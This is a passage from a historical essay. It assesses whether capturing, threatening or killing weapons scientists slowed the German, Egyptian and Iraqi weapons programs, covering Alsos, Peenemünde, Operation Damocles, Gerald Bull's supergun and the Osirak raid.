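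At a dinner that week, Berg heard Heisenberg lament that Germany was going to lose the war. Someone who expected to hand Hitler an atomic bomb within months would probably not have talked that way. Berg never drew the pistol, and the Americans lost interest in killing Heisenberg. The writer Sam Kean told Smithsonian that Berg would have had almost no chance of getting away with an assassination.

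Berg made the right decision on poor evidence, which could easily have led a nervous agent to the wrong one. The Allies already had better evidence. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress, partly because Heisenberg's movements were so easy to follow. In November 1944, a few weeks before the lecture, Goudsmit read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves would not accept this as final while any doubt remained. A public assassination in Zurich would have gained the Allies nothing and would have shown the Germans that their enemies took atomic bombs very seriously.

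### The Alsos Mission

Goudsmit was in Strasbourg as scientific head of the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers, scientists and intelligence officers that Groves had helped set up in late 1943. The mission, commanded by Colonel Boris Pash, followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany to find out how far the German project had come. "Alsos" is Greek for "groves". Groves was horrified when a colleague told him this, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but he kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention.

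The Strasbourg documents included letters to and from Heisenberg. They showed that the German work was on a small scale and helped the team locate the scientists. Much of the project had moved to small towns in southwestern Germany to escape the bombing of Berlin, and Heisenberg's group built its last reactor there, in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

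In the last week of April 1945, Pash's men entered the area ahead of the French troops who were due to occupy it, dismantled the reactor and arrested most of the physicists. Heisenberg had already left by bicycle for his family's house in the Bavarian Alps, where Pash captured him in early May. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*, the mission captured most of the key scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents.

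These arrests did not halt or delay a weapon, since the Germans had no bomb and the war was nearly over. By then Groves wanted to keep the scientists and the uranium from the French and, even more, from the Soviets. In March 1945, at his request, American bombers wrecked a uranium-processing works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because the Red Army was about to capture it.

### Farm Hall

In July 1945 the Allies moved ten of the scientists to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and held them there until January 1946. Heisenberg and Diebner were among them, as were Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann and Lise Meitner, and Max von Laue, who had never worked on the nuclear project. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the rooms.

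On August 6 the ten learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. According to Goudsmit, they did not believe it at first. Heisenberg's first attempts to explain to the others how such a bomb might work were muddled, and he greatly overestimated the uranium it needed. About a week later he gave them a lecture that had most of the physics right. Knowing that a bomb worked seems to have been enough for him to reconstruct the theory in days, which suggests that something other than theory had held the Germans back.

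Readers have often used the recordings to support what they already believed. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) gives examples of the scientists' conflicting remarks. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close friend, suggested that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Erich Bagge called it absurd for him to speak for everyone. Hahn said he would have sabotaged the war if he could, while Karl Wirtz thought an all-out effort from 1939 would have worked. Two days after Hiroshima, the scientists agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work that differed in places from what they had been telling each other. Laue later called this the *Lesart*, or version. According to the form that spread after the war, German scientists had only ever wanted a peaceful reactor.

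The transcripts are also incomplete. The British reused their recording disks, so no sound survives. They transcribed only what they considered important, mostly technical talk, and almost all of what remains is an English translation. Physics Today still reports that historians generally read the transcripts as support for Walker's view that officials and scientists had thought a bomb would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly, and that the scientists had not conspired to keep it from Hitler. This view agrees with the decisions of 1942, which are recorded in documents that do not depend on anyone's memory.

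### Which experts the Soviet Union got

None of the ten men held at Farm Hall worked on the Soviet bomb. After their release they returned to the western zones of Germany, where Heisenberg rebuilt a physics institute. Keeping them from the Soviets was the clearest result of their capture, but it probably mattered little, because Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviets a description of a working bomb, which no one at Farm Hall could have provided.

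Soviet teams also searched Germany in 1945. They recruited the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Gustav Hertz and the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, who worked on separating uranium isotopes. Nikolaus Riehl, an industrial chemist, was less famous but probably more useful. He knew how to make very pure uranium metal and helped the Soviets produce it for their first reactors. They made him a Hero of Socialist Labor. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian found in a prisoner-of-war camp, worked with other captured specialists on a gas centrifuge. He took the idea to the West after his release in 1956, and most modern enrichment centrifuges are based on it.

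The Soviets also found roughly 100 tons of uranium compounds, which they later said had saved them at least a year. They were short of uranium, so the find sped up their program in a way that a few more theorists would not have. They tested their first bomb in August 1949. Houghton recounts that American intelligence had thought 1953 the earliest probable date. Whatever the Americans gained by holding Heisenberg, they badly overestimated how far behind the Soviets were.

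### The raid on Peenemünde

The Allies did try to kill German experts in one case. On the night of August 17, 1943, nearly 600 British heavy bombers attacked Peenemünde, the German army's center on the Baltic coast for developing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The planners chose three targets: the housing estate where the scientists and technicians lived, the factory that was to build the rockets, and the experimental works. The first wave was to hit the housing estate and kill as many specialists as possible in their beds.

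Some of the first marker flares fell about two miles too far south, on the Trassenheide camp, which housed foreign laborers. The bombs killed an estimated 500 to 600 of them. Most were Poles, and many had been forced to work there. Laborers at the site had smuggled out some of the information that led the British to Peenemünde. About 180 Germans also died, and Britain lost 40 aircraft.

Walter Thiel, who had led the design of the V-2's engine, was among the Germans killed, along with his family. Wernher von Braun, the technical director, and General Walter Dornberger, who ran the program, survived. Thiel was about as valuable a target as the attackers could have hoped to kill, but his engine had already carried a rocket to the edge of space in October 1942. The program still needed him for later engines, though much less for the V-2 itself. The V-2's most stubborn fault in the following months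 was that rockets kept breaking up in flight, and other engineers had to solve that problem.

Estimates of the delay range from four to six weeks, in Dornberger's memoirs, to at least two months, in many British histories. Dornberger was defending his program's reputation, and Bomber Command, which had lost 40 crews, had reason to prefer the higher number. Neither estimate separates the delay caused by the deaths from the delay caused by damage to buildings or the decision to move production elsewhere. The first V-2s struck Paris and London in September 1944. Even a two-month delay may have mattered, since without it the attacks might have begun in July, while the Allies were still fighting in Normandy. The Allies needed only a short delay because the end of the war was in sight.

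After the raid the regime moved V-2 production into tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, where it used concentration camp prisoners. About 20,000 prisoners died in that camp complex, Mittelbau-Dora, from exhaustion, disease, hunger and executions. The raid gave the regime a reason to go underground quickly, though the SS was already looking for ways to take over rocket production.

### The competition for rocket engineers

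In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the same engineers. Von Braun led several hundred of his staff south, away from the Red Army, and surrendered to the Americans in May. American troops reached the Nordhausen tunnels before the Soviets, who were to occupy the region, and shipped home the parts for about 100 rockets. The United States eventually brought over about 1,600 German specialists under a program that became known as Operation Paperclip, partly to use their skills and partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. President Truman had barred active Nazis, but officials rewrote some of the files to get around the rule. Von Braun had been an SS officer. His group built missiles for the US Army and later the Saturn V rocket, which carried astronauts to the Moon.

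The Soviets had to recruit from the specialists who were left. They set up rocket institutes in their occupation zone and offered Germans good pay to work there. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist from Peenemünde, accepted partly because he could stay in Germany. Early on October 22, 1946, in Operation Osoaviakhim, Soviet troops and police rounded up more than 2,500 specialists from many industries, including Gröttrup, and put them on trains to the Soviet Union with about 4,000 relatives.

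The Soviets put most of the rocket specialists on an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where the Germans produced designs and answered questions. The main work was kept from them and given to Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev. Korolev's team first copied the V-2, flying its version in 1948, and then moved on to larger rockets of Soviet design. The Germans went home in the early 1950s, and a few rocket engineers from the wartime program later worked for Egypt. In October 1957 one of Korolev's rockets put the first satellite into orbit, almost four months before von Braun's team launched the first American one.

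The United States had therefore denied the Soviet Union the best rocket designers in the world and still reached orbit second, partly because Washington had first given the satellite job to a different team. But the Soviets had the hardware, some of the drawings and several years of access to German staff who could explain them. With that, a large group of capable engineers was able to learn the rest by building rockets.

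## How German rocket experts were driven out of Egypt

By the late 1950s several of the engineers who had built Hitler's rockets were working at a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, where they felt underused. In 1959 they offered to build missiles for Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israel spent the next few years trying to stop them, and by mid-1965 the senior engineers had left. Egypt never produced a usable missile from their work. The Germans had several reasons to leave, and Israel's attacks may not have been the most important.

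### A program that ran on hired engineers

After the 1956 Suez war, Nasser doubted that his bombers could get through to Israel, so he wanted missiles. He first asked the Soviet Union for rockets, but it refused. Egypt had tried to build artillery rockets with German help earlier in the decade, but could not get good enough steel, propellants and fuses. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Missile Chronology* (2011), nearly all the Germans on that project had left by 1958, without any reported threats.

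Two veterans of that project, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, came back in 1960 with Eugen Sänger, the head of the Stuttgart institute. They brought designs based on the V-2 and on two other German and French rockets, and took management posts in the new program, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Missile Overview*. Their plant, Factory 333, in the Cairo suburb of Heliopolis, employed about 1,000 people, roughly 250 of them German. The three leaders had recruited a core group of about 35 highly experienced scientists and technicians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's 2018 book on Israeli assassinations. Egypt gave them huge salaries and luxurious housing.

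The program lost its first leader, Sänger, without violence. West Germany pressed him to come home, and he resigned late in 1961. Work slowed, but two missiles were already complete and Pilz took over the factory.

In July 1962 Egypt made four test flights of two types of missile, the al-Zafir and the larger al-Qahir. In theory they could fly about 370 and 600 kilometers, far enough to hit Israeli cities. Egypt planned to build 900 missiles by 1970, including a third type.

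The engineers had not solved guidance. These missiles could steer only while their engines burned, so a small error in direction or speed in the first minute or so would become an error of miles at the target. In December 1963 American intelligence analysts thought Egypt might deploy a few missiles by mid-1964. Each would carry a warhead of at most 500 pounds, and only half would land within about 5 to 10 miles of their targets. The analysts concluded that "their military value would be trifling", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963). Even this forecast assumed that the West Germans would stay and that foreign parts would keep arriving, according to an American estimate held by the National Security Archive.

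### Operation Damocles

Israel was much more alarmed. On August 16, 1962, Isser Harel, the head of Mossad, showed Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion a stolen order in which Pilz listed the materials for 900 missiles. Israeli experts feared that Egypt would arm them with radioactive and chemical warheads. But Mossad had also learned that work on the guidance system was so far behind that Egypt could not start mass production. Harel reasoned that Egypt would need the Germans until the guidance worked, and that the project would collapse without them. He proposed to kidnap or kill the people working on guidance.

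Harel's agents could not find Pilz, so their first victim was Heinz Krug, who ran the Munich company that served as the project's European front. Krug disappeared on September 11, 1962. According to Bergman, Mossad abducted him, took him to Israel and interrogated him for months, while spreading rumors that he had run off with the money or that the Egyptians had killed him. Krug told his captors a great deal and offered to return to Munich as their agent, but Harel decided that he might betray them and had one of his men shoot him.

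In a rival version, Otto Skorzeny, a former Nazi commando leader whom Mossad had recruited, killed Krug near Munich. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates Skorzeny's hiring to 1963, which would be too late for him to have done it for Mossad. No government has published a file that settles the matter.

In late November 1962 a parcel bomb addressed to Pilz exploded in his Cairo office and injured his secretary. Another parcel, sent to the rocket factory in Heliopolis, killed five Egyptian workers. In February 1963 a squad led by Yitzhak Shamir, a future Israeli prime minister, targeted Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on the V-2. It tried to kill him twice and failed.

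The agents also threatened the Germans and their families. Early in 1963 an Israeli agent, Joseph Ben-Gal, and an Austrian, Otto Joklik, met Goercke's daughter Heidi in Switzerland and told her to persuade her father to leave Egypt if she cared about his safety and her own. Goercke worked on guidance, so he was a better target than Krug if Harel's reasoning was right. Joklik had worked on the Egyptian program and was the source of the claim that Egypt wanted to fill its warheads with radioactive waste. Swiss police arrested both men. A court convicted them and Switzerland expelled them, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt 500 Still at Work There* recounts. Israel claimed that its agents used only "peaceful persuasion".

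The arrests became a scandal at a bad time for Ben-Gurion, who was building a relationship with West Germany and secretly receiving arms from it. Meanwhile, Harel had planted stories in the press about terrible weapons the Germans were making. In March 1963 Ben-Gurion ordered an end to the attacks and Harel resigned. Shamir and others quit in protest. Harel's successor, Meir Amit, thought Harel had exaggerated the danger.

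American officials reviewed Israel's evidence and similarly found the Egyptian effort "far less menacing" than Israel suggested, with no sign of radiological warheads, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. They suspected that Israel was publicizing the Germans' work partly to excuse its agents' operations in Europe, and perhaps to prepare a justification for its own nuclear program.

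### Why the engineers went home

The attacks had killed Krug and five Egyptian workers, but none of the program's leading engineers. If fear of the attacks drove the Germans out, most should have left in 1963, but accounts disagree on when they left. Some put the exodus at the end of 1963. One Nuclear Threat Initiative entry places a mass departure in 1964 and attributes it to the Israeli attacks, while another attributes many departures to a diplomatic quarrel in 1965.

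News reports from the time support the later date. After the Swiss trial, Germans in Cairo told reporters that about 500 of them were still at work, including the engineers building jet aircraft, and that two Germans were applying for every vacant job. They had reason to sound confident, but other reports also suggest that Egypt could still recruit. About 125 of the 500 had planned to leave at the end of 1964 for better-paid jobs in West Germany. More than 120 new technicians and engineers arrived from early December on, two years after the parcel bombs, and the total rose, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt*. The reports don't show whether the newcomers were as good as the people they replaced.

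At least 80 Germans went home within five months in 1965. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo Worked on Rockets* reports that Egypt was short of the hard currency it needed to pay them, and that the West German government and German companies were offering them money to return. Morale had also dropped because Cairo and Bonn were quarreling over West Germany's decision to open diplomatic relations with Israel. Pilz then refused to renew his contract and left Cairo secretly. According to the agency's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts Seeks to Replace Them*, his lawyer confirmed that no German still held a senior post in the missile program, though Nasser was still looking for replacements.

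Soviet missiles came too late to explain the departures. Moscow agreed to supply short-range Frog rockets only at the end of 1965, and it withheld the longer-range Scud until 1973. But the Soviet missiles help explain why Egypt did not try harder to rebuild its German team.

Owen Sirrs, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, attributes the scientists' departure to both West Germany's effort to bring them home and Israeli coercion, according to a review of his book, Middle East Quarterly's *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (2007). That seems fair, though the timing suggests that money mattered more. Fear may have made a good offer from Stuttgart more attractive, and Israel's complaints in Bonn probably helped produce the offers. But the only clear case where money was a factor and fear was not is the earlier rocket project, which lost its Germans in the 1950s when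 Egypt stopped supporting it.

### What Egypt lost

American forecasts give a rough idea of the delay. At the end of 1963, analysts thought Egypt might field a few missiles by mid-1964. In January 1967, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected none before 1970 and still reported guidance problems. In little more than three years, the expected date had slipped by about six years. Not all of this delay was due to the Germans' departure, since they had worked on guidance for years without success.

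A lack of parts may have held the program back more than a lack of experts did. In 1966 Israel gave Washington an estimate which implied that Egypt needed only gyroscopes, which let a missile sense its direction, to activate 50 to 60 stockpiled missiles, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. If so, export controls on gyroscopes could have stopped Egypt whether or not Pilz, an expert in rocket design and engines, stayed in Cairo. But Egyptian scientists claimed that year to have built a working guidance system themselves.

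Driving out the German experts probably did not end Egypt's missile program. Egypt halted it after its defeat in the June 1967 war, to spend the money on conventional forces. In 1971 it took the missiles out of storage and tested them. The al-Qahir flew at most 8 kilometers, and the crew could aim it only by tilting the launch rail. General Saad el-Shazli, the chief of staff, called it "medieval" but deployed it anyway because he thought anything was better than nothing.

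Egypt's own missile program therefore halted, but this only delayed its effort to get missiles that could reach Israel. In 1973 the Soviet Union delivered Scuds, which had a range of about 300 kilometers and missed by a few hundred meters on average. Averell Harriman, a senior American diplomat, had reportedly argued years earlier that Egypt would depend more on the Soviet Union without the Germans. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Department Strongly Criticized for Stand on German Scientists* quotes a newspaper editorial that ridiculed him for it. He was largely right, although the Soviets kept control over how Egypt used the Scuds. That arrangement may have suited Israel better than 900 missiles under Nasser's command.

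Pilz's lawyer said Pilz was living in Germany, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that he left Egypt in 1965 or 1966 to work on China's ballistic missiles. If that is true, the campaign helped move a rocket designer to China, which could make better use of his skills than Egypt could.

Egypt lost another missile project after American authorities arrested Abdel Kader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket scientist in the United States, in June 1988. He was smuggling American parts for the Condor II, a missile that Egypt was developing with Argentina and Iraq. The Defense Intelligence Agency doubted that the partners could finish it without him. Washington used the scandal to press Egypt, and Egypt told Washington the following year that it had pulled out. Like Krug, Helmy was valuable because he could buy what the engineers lacked. His arrest was public, and the evidence embarrassed his employers.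 Washington was also persuading its allies to restrain the project's suppliers, so the arrest was not the only reason Egypt lost the project.

### Hired foreigners and a state's own scientists

The Germans were unusually easy to remove because they could leave. They had fixed contracts, homes in Europe and a government that wanted them back. Their relatives lived where Israeli agents could reach them. They were working for a foreign country for pay, so a better salary in Stuttgart could compete with what Egypt offered. Some Iranian physicists have reportedly received threatening calls from Israel, but they can't let a contract run out and go home. They may also believe in the program, and their government may not let them resign or travel.

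Foreign staff are also less likely to leave successors behind. Egypt had hired the Germans because it had few rocket engineers of its own, and five years was not long enough to train a team that could finish the guidance system. Hired experts are easier to remove, but Nasser could recruit replacements from the same market for as long as he could pay.

### Offers without threats

Governments have also tried to draw weapons scientists away with money and jobs alone. The largest effort gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar center opened in Kyiv. The scientists did the research at their own institutes.

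The centers were not trying to end Russia's own weapons program. A scientist could take a grant and keep his weapons job, so part of the money may have subsidized the laboratories. No one knows how many scientists would have emigrated without the grants. Some did work abroad. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist from Ukraine, spent several years in Iran from the mid-1990s, and Western experts believe he helped its engineers with explosives useful for a bomb. He says he only taught them to make tiny diamonds. If the Western experts are right, one departure could matter more than hundreds of successful grants. Russia left the Moscow center in 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

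American newspapers reported that the CIA began an effort around 2005 to persuade people in Iran's nuclear program to defect, and that it produced only a handful of defectors. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian researcher, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. American officials said he had come willingly and that the CIA had promised him $5 million, while he claimed that it had kidnapped him. Mossad had used Goercke's daughter to get him out of Egypt, but Amiri's wife and young son were still in Iran. He went back in 2010, and Iran executed him in 2016.

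A program can also lose its scientists when nobody is trying to take them. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that this happened in Yugoslavia. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, had nuclear weapons ambitions. The United States, the Soviet Union and European states all gave the country generous civilian nuclear help under Atoms for Peace, the policy of sharing peaceful nuclear technology, with minimal controls against military use. The program collapsed, although critics of the policy would expect a country in this position to get closer to a bomb.

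Hymans explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's theory that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit), complain (voice), or stay and put up with it (loyalty). Contact with foreign laboratories gave Yugoslav scientists careers elsewhere and the confidence to argue with their superiors, so fewer of them chose loyalty. A government that wants a bomb has to get its best people to spend years on secret work that other countries condemn, which is harder when those people have other options.

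Hymans concedes that Atoms for Peace helped some states toward a weapon, and India is the usual example. Statistical studies also conflict. Matthew Fuhrmann found that civilian cooperation has, on average, made proliferation more likely, while some of Philipp Bleek's models show the opposite, which Bleek suspected was due to a factor he had not measured. Yugoslavia is one case, and Hymans says only that foreign ties accelerated the collapse of its program, which might have failed anyway. Tito's scientists could also leave the country, whereas a government that closes its borders can keep such scientists working.

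## The killing of Gerald Bull and Iraq's weapons programs

In the 1980s Iraq hired Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer, to build an enormous gun, much as Egypt had hired German engineers to build its missiles. For its nuclear program, Iraq employed its own scientists. A gunman killed Bull in March 1990, and Iraq never finished the gun. An engineer in the nuclear program was killed in 1980, and Israel bombed the program's main reactor a year later, but by 1990 the program was far larger than it had been before these attacks.

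### From a research gun to Project Babylon

In the 1960s Bull led HARP, the High Altitude Research Project, which the American and Canadian defense departments funded. It used large guns instead of rockets to launch projectiles into the upper atmosphere. One of its 16-inch guns, at Yuma in Arizona, shot a projectile to a height of 180 kilometers, which is still the record for a gun. Bull hoped to launch satellites the same way, but the governments cut his budget in 1967.

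Bull took over the project's equipment, founded the Space Research Corporation on the border between Quebec and Vermont, and earned money by designing artillery. His best-known weapon, a 155-millimeter howitzer, could hit a target nearly 40 kilometers away, and manufacturers in several countries built versions of it. He also supplied arms to South Africa in breach of a United Nations embargo. An American court convicted him in 1980, he went to prison, and his company collapsed.

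After the prosecution, Bull resumed his weapons work in Brussels and sold his skills to China and Iraq, putting him further out of American and Canadian reach. In 1988 Iraq paid $25 million for what became Project Babylon, according to Newser's *The Story Behind Saddam's Supergun*. The plan included two guns with barrels more than 150 meters long and a one-meter bore. Bull would first test the design on a smaller gun, Baby Babylon, with a 350-millimeter bore.

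Bull's company designed the guns, and European factories made most of the parts. Two English firms, Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers, supplied steel tubes for the barrels, labeled for shipping as part of a petrochemical project. Other components came from Germany, France, Spain, Switzerland and Italy. By early 1990 Iraq had built the small gun and fired test shots from it, which revealed problems with the seals between the barrel sections. Most of the barrel sections for the first large gun had reached a hillside in Iraq, but Iraq never fired that gun.

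### Whether the gun would have worked

Bull wanted the supergun to launch satellites, but Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industries, later said that Iraq wanted to use it to attack them. Kamel said a shell from the gun would have exploded in space and sprayed a sticky material on a spy satellite to blind it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein's Failed "Supergun"*. British investigators said the gun could fire a nuclear shell at Iran.

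A gun alone could not have put anything in orbit. Without air resistance, a shell would have to leave the muzzle at about 1.9 kilometers per second to reach 180 kilometers, HARP's record altitude. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometers per second, which takes about 17 times as much energy per kilogram. The gun would have replaced only the first part of a launch, and a rocket inside the shell would have had to survive the firing and then supply the remaining speed. To reach 2 kilometers per second within a 150-meter barrel, a shell has to accelerate at an average of more than 1,300 times the acceleration of gravity.

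The gun would have made a poor weapon too. Its projectiles would have flown farther than Iraq's Scud missiles and been harder to intercept, but the barrel lay along a hillside, so crews could not have turned it toward a new target. An enemy that found the gun could have destroyed it from the air. The United States had built nuclear artillery shells that survived harsher launches, but Iraq had not yet built a nuclear bomb of any kind. The large gun might well have fired if Bull had fixed the seals, but it probably would not have threatened Iraq's neighbors much more than Iraq's missiles already did.

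### What ended Project Babylon

On March 22, 1990, a killer with a silenced pistol shot Bull five times at close range outside his apartment in Brussels, according to the South China Morning Post's *The supergun that never was*. Parts of the gun continued to leave Britain for Iraq for two weeks after his death, until April 5. On April 10 customs officers detained eight steel tubes at Teesport, in northeast England, and other governments then stopped parts in Turkey and across Europe. British officers arrested Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist who had worked with Bull, but the prosecution later collapsed. In August Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United Nations imposed a trade embargo within days. In August 1991, after the Gulf War, UN inspectors found a gun barrel fixed to a hillside in northern Iraq. They destroyed a prototype, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

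British ministers credited customs. Lord Waddington told the House of Lords there was "no doubt" that customs had prevented the gun's development (Hansard, 1992). But his government needed a success. An American diplomat in London had reported "growing embarrassment" over what the trade department had known (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker (Iraqi supergun affair)*). According to Smithsonian Magazine, however, the project went cold after Bull's death. Bull's death and the customs seizure were only 19 days apart, so the outcome alone can't show which mattered more.

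Killing Bull probably hastened the end of the project by a few months at most. Without the killing, the seizures would still have left the large gun short of parts, and the August embargo would have kept Iraq from replacing them. If customs had missed the tubes, Iraq might have had a complete barrel by August, but with faulty seals and no chief designer. Bull's colleagues could perhaps have fixed the seals, but most of them went back to Canada, according to Intel Today's *30 Years Ago — Gerald Bull Is Assassinated in Brussels* (2020). The murder may have frightened them, but the seizures had also left them with little to work on, and Cowley's arrest showed that they might face prosecution.

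Governments could have stopped the gun earlier without violence. In 1988 a member of Parliament, Sir Hal Miller, contacted the British government about Walter Somers's order for tubes. Officials wrongly concluded that the tubes did not need an export license. A correct decision might have held up the barrels almost two years before Bull was killed. The trade department later acknowledged three approaches from Walter Somers and two letters from Sheffield Forgemasters' engineering company about equipment for the gun, according to Hansard (1990). In Washington, a panel that reviewed nuclear-related exports recommended letting Bull buy computers, despite his conviction and concerns that he was working on Iraqi military projects.

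### Who killed Bull

Belgium never solved the murder. The killer left behind the $20,000 Bull was carrying, so robbery is an unlikely motive. Intel Today's *35 Years Ago — Gerald Bull Is Assassinated in Brussels* (2025) quotes a February 1991 *Washington Post* article, which reported that senior Israeli intelligence officials had claimed responsibility in interviews. The officials said Mossad had learned that Bull was helping Iraq acquire weapons of mass destruction. Bull's family also blamed Israel, which denied any involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun*.

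Israel is the most likely culprit, but unnamed officials might claim a killing that made their service look formidable. Bull also had many dangerous customers. He had reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq, which fought each other for most of the 1980s. Other suspects include the CIA, British intelligence and the governments of Chile, Syria, South Africa and Iraq. If someone killed him over an old arms deal, his death is not evidence of whether killing weapons designers works as a policy.

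Intruders broke into Bull's apartment several times before his death and once replaced his drinking glasses with a different set. Duns writes in *The Scientist Who Knew Too Much* that Bull told friends he felt someone was warning him. If so, the warning did not make him quit. Like the Germans in Cairo, he could have gone home, but Iraq was paying for an idea he had pursued since the 1960s, and a better salary elsewhere would not have made up for losing that.

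### El-Meshad and the Osirak reactor

Iraq's nuclear program also began with foreign suppliers. In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. The reactor could produce some plutonium, and Saddam, then vice president, publicly described the purchase as a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

Israel tried to stop the project before the reactor could start. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core as it awaited shipment on the French coast. Bombers also attacked the offices of Italian and French suppliers. On June 14, 1980, someone beat Yahya El-Meshad to death in a Paris hotel room, and the police never identified the killer. Tobey writes that El-Meshad led Iraq's nuclear program. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, by the political scientist Dan Reiter, describes him only as an Egyptian engineer who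 worked for it. Reiter adds that Israeli agents may also have killed two Iraqi engineers. The project continued, and France delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel in 1980.

Saddam did more damage to his own program than the killings did. In 1979 his police arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior scientist, over alleged links to a banned opposition party. They then arrested Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had complained about al-Shahristani's arrest. By 1981 the program was drifting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, which also concludes that the killings had no material effect.

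On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had begun operating. The danger this removed depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and estimates varied widely. The Israelis expected about 8 kilograms a year, the French about 4, the Iraqis about 2 and the CIA only 1. An advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms and a cruder one more, so making enough for a first bomb would have taken less than a year by the Israeli estimate but at least five years by the CIA's. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians and international inspectors. Reiter reports that diverting enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. France could have ended the effort by cutting off the fuel.

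### The secret program after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar back to work and later put him in charge of the nuclear program. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and should build it in secret. So the raid that destroyed the reactor helped bring back a scientist who was probably more valuable to the program than El-Meshad had been. According to Reiter, the effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes a lower figure of 5,000 people from the journalist Bob Woodward, which is still more than ten times the original staff.

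The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists and used new Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, and it put much of its money into electromagnetic separation. This method bends a beam of uranium atoms with powerful magnets, which deflect the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than the rest.

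The new program ran badly. In 1985 its leaders promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. In April 1987 Jafar nervously reported that his team still could not get reliable results from magnetic separation and would miss the deadline (Braut-Hegghammer, *Unclear Physics*, excerpted in The Page 99 Test, 2016). Scientists spent days in meetings blaming each other (Braut-Hegghammer, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, 2016). Saddam eventually gave the program to Hussein Kamel, who bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

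Defenders of the raid say it delayed Iraq's program long enough to matter. The strongest version in Reiter's account is Jeremy Tamsett's argument that losing the reactor forced Iraq into enrichment problems it could not solve before the 1991 war. Reiter answers that inspectors would have stopped Iraq from making plutonium anyway, and that in 1991 its scientists still had not solved basic problems of bomb design, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. If he is right, having the material earlier would not have produced a bomb by then. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) would rather have faced a reactor under inspection than a hidden enrichment program.

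The raid was not the only reason the program grew. Saddam had told aides since at least 1978 that he needed nuclear weapons, and Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran. Iraqi scientists also had reason to present their work as a response to an attack. Reiter thinks one of them, Imad Khadduri, probably exaggerated when he claimed that the weapons program began only after the raid. But Saddam's meeting with Jafar and the move into secrecy both came soon after the bombing, so it is hard to believe that the raid had no effect. In *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, Carpenter and Grufman (2011) write that Braut-Hegghammer treated Iraq's situation as unusual and warned against using it to predict the results of other attacks.

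American-led bombing in 1991 missed much of the hidden enrichment program. International inspectors found and dismantled it after Iraq's defeat.

### One designer and a state's own staff

Iraq's supergun and nuclear projects both bought critical parts from abroad, and the war over Kuwait cut off both. They differed most in how the loss of one person affected them. Bull was the supergun's chief designer, his company employed the other specialists, and no Iraqi institution had spent years learning to build such guns. When he died, the project lost the person who had conceived the gun and knew its history, and his staff had homes in Canada to return to. El-Meshad was also a hired foreigner, but Iraq had trained physicists of its own who could take over his work, so his death may not have delayed anything important.

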